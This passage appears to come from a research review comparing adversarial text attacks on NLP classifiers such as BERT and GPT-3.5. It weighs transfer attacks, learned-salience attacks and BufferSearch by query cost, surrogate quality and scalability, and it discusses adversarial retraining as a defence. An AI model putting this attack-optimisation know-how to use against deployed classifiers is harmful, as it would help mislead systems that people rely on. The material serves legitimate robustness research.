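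CT-GAT comes closest to avoiding this criticism, because its attacker needs no data for the victim's task. But its success rate on tasks missing from its training data ranged from 4.2% to 99.2%, so success evidently depends on how well the new task fits the ones it was trained on.

### The quality of training

Poor training affects the two methods differently. Hossam and colleagues retrained Explain2Attack's selector on the victim's outputs, and in the one case where this made the ranking worse, the attack needed almost 50% more queries but still cut the victim's accuracy from 88.78% to 0.08%.

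This protection lasts only as long as the attacker can keep querying the victim. With a limit of 500 queries per text, many of those attacks would have run out of queries before they succeeded. A transfer attacker never has this protection, because the crafting stage doesn't involve the victim.

Learned salience could also improve as an attack goes on. Hossam and colleagues planned to add the intermediate texts from their attacks and the victim's outputs to the selector's training data. The attack already makes those queries, so this would require no extra ones. A transfer attacker could at most learn whether each finished text worked.

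It is also hard to tell what good training means for a transfer attack, because a copy's accuracy may not show how well its texts transfer. He and colleagues' BERT-base and BERT-large copies of the same victim differed by only 0.2 points in accuracy, but by about ten points in the share of their texts that transferred.

Demontis and colleagues suggest another measure. They trained a simple and a complex version of each type of classifier, mostly by varying the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. The simple versions were better surrogates on average. To explain this, they measured how much a surrogate's loss on the same input varies with the sample of data it learned from:

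V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

where E is the average over surrogates trained on different samples. Suppose two samples give a complex surrogate losses of 0.2 and 1.8, and a simple one losses of 0.9 and 1.1. Both average 1.0, but V is 0.64 for the complex surrogate and 0.01 for the simple one. A weakness that the attacker finds in the complex surrogate may have come from the accidents of one sample, in which case the victim is unlikely to share it.

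An attacker can estimate V by training the surrogate several times, so part of the problem with training quality can be fixed without querying the victim. The drawback is that attacks on the simpler models needed larger changes to the input, which in a text would mean altering more words.

It's unclear how well this advice applies to language models. The neural networks that Demontis and colleagues used as surrogates had only two hidden layers, and they warn against comparing complexity across different types of model. Results from He and colleagues suggest that matching the victim can matter more than simplicity, since the BERT-base copy was the better surrogate for a BERT-base victim and the BERT-large copy was better for a BERT-large victim.

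### The cost of preparation

Whether preparation is expensive depends on how many texts the attacker has. He and colleagues' copy of the Yelp classifier took 520,000 queries, so it would break even with BufferSearch, at 347.4 queries per text, after about 1,500 texts if both attacks always succeeded. But only 35.5% of the texts made on the copy misled the victim, while BufferSearch succeeded on nearly all of its texts. Counted per success, the copy becomes cheaper only above

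520,000 / (0.355 × 347.4) ≈ 4,200 texts

The complaint about the preparation involved is therefore fair for anyone with a few hundred texts. Preparing a copy also requires querying the victim, whereas Explain2Attack, in its original form, trains its selector on a public dataset.

The cost is small either way. At Google's prices, the queries for the copy cost $520 and a BufferSearch attack costs about 35 cents. Training the copy is also quick, so it would be an exaggeration to say that it takes "lots of extra efforts", as Lv and colleagues say of the training for learned salience.

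However, attackers don't have to do all the preparation themselves. The attacker in He and colleagues' work starts from a BERT that Google trained and released for free. Once somebody has trained CT-GAT's generator, others can use it on new tasks. Yuan and colleagues had to train 63 classifiers to produce their replacement rules, but anyone can reuse them. On AG News, the rules misled LSTMs 75.9% of the time, compared with 64.1% for PWWS, a query-based attack that used about 176 queries per text. But against BERT on film reviews, they did clearly worse than PWWS.

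Public models can also make transfer more likely, since a surrogate and a victim that start from the same model should share more weaknesses. The lower transfer rates from He and colleagues' mismatched copies are consistent with this. An attacker would lose this advantage against a company that trains its own language model and keeps it private.

The same reply applies to learned salience. Someone could publish a trained Explain2Attack selector for others to use against any victim in a similar domain. Sharing the work therefore weakens Lv and colleagues' objection to both methods equally.

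Defenders can use shared attacks too. A company could download a published generator or list of rules and retrain its classifier on the texts they produce. Lv and colleagues tried something similar by retraining BERT on film reviews that BufferSearch had altered. When they ran BufferSearch again, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 14.1%, compared with 3.5% before retraining, and needed 81.6 queries instead of 63.0. Retraining also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by two points, to 85.9%. The protection was modest, but BufferSearch could adapt to the retrained model by querying it. Retraining would probably work better against a fixed list of replacements, which can't adapt.

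### Large victims, long texts and new tasks

Lv and colleagues refer to "large-scale intelligent NLP systems" in their remark on scale, and cite the 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They don't explain what would fail to scale, and the objection is much stronger for some kinds of growth than for others.

A larger victim doesn't require a larger surrogate or more preparation. SEP-Attack used only small classifiers against GPT-3.5, and Explain2Attack's selector stays the same size whatever the victim. But the attack may work less often on a larger victim. On AG News, SEP-Attack misled GPT-3.5 only a little more than half as often as it misled BERT, although size isn't the only difference between the two models.

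For long texts, the objection applies better to BufferSearch than to the methods it criticises. Ranking the words of an average IMDB review takes about 215 queries, which is about 43% of the 501.6 queries BufferSearch used against BERT and 62% of the 345.5 it used against the WordCNN. Explain2Attack ranks the words without queries at any text length, and transfer attacks craft the whole text without them. A long text can even be easier to attack by transfer when the limit on changes is a percentage of the words. A 15% limit allows three changed words in a 20-word review and 32 in a 215-word review, so the attacker has more chances to change a word that affects the victim's prediction.

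Transfer attacks gain an advantage over learned salience as the number of texts grows. The surrogate and the learned selector each need to be prepared only once, but learned salience still needs queries for every text in its second stage.

New tasks are a greater obstacle. For each one, Explain2Attack, SEP-Attack and Q-faker need new labelled data and some new training. The attacker in He et al. has to copy each new victim separately, even when two victims do the same task. VDBA and CT-GAT need no labels, but CT-GAT succeeded at most 14.8% of the time on the two spam datasets.
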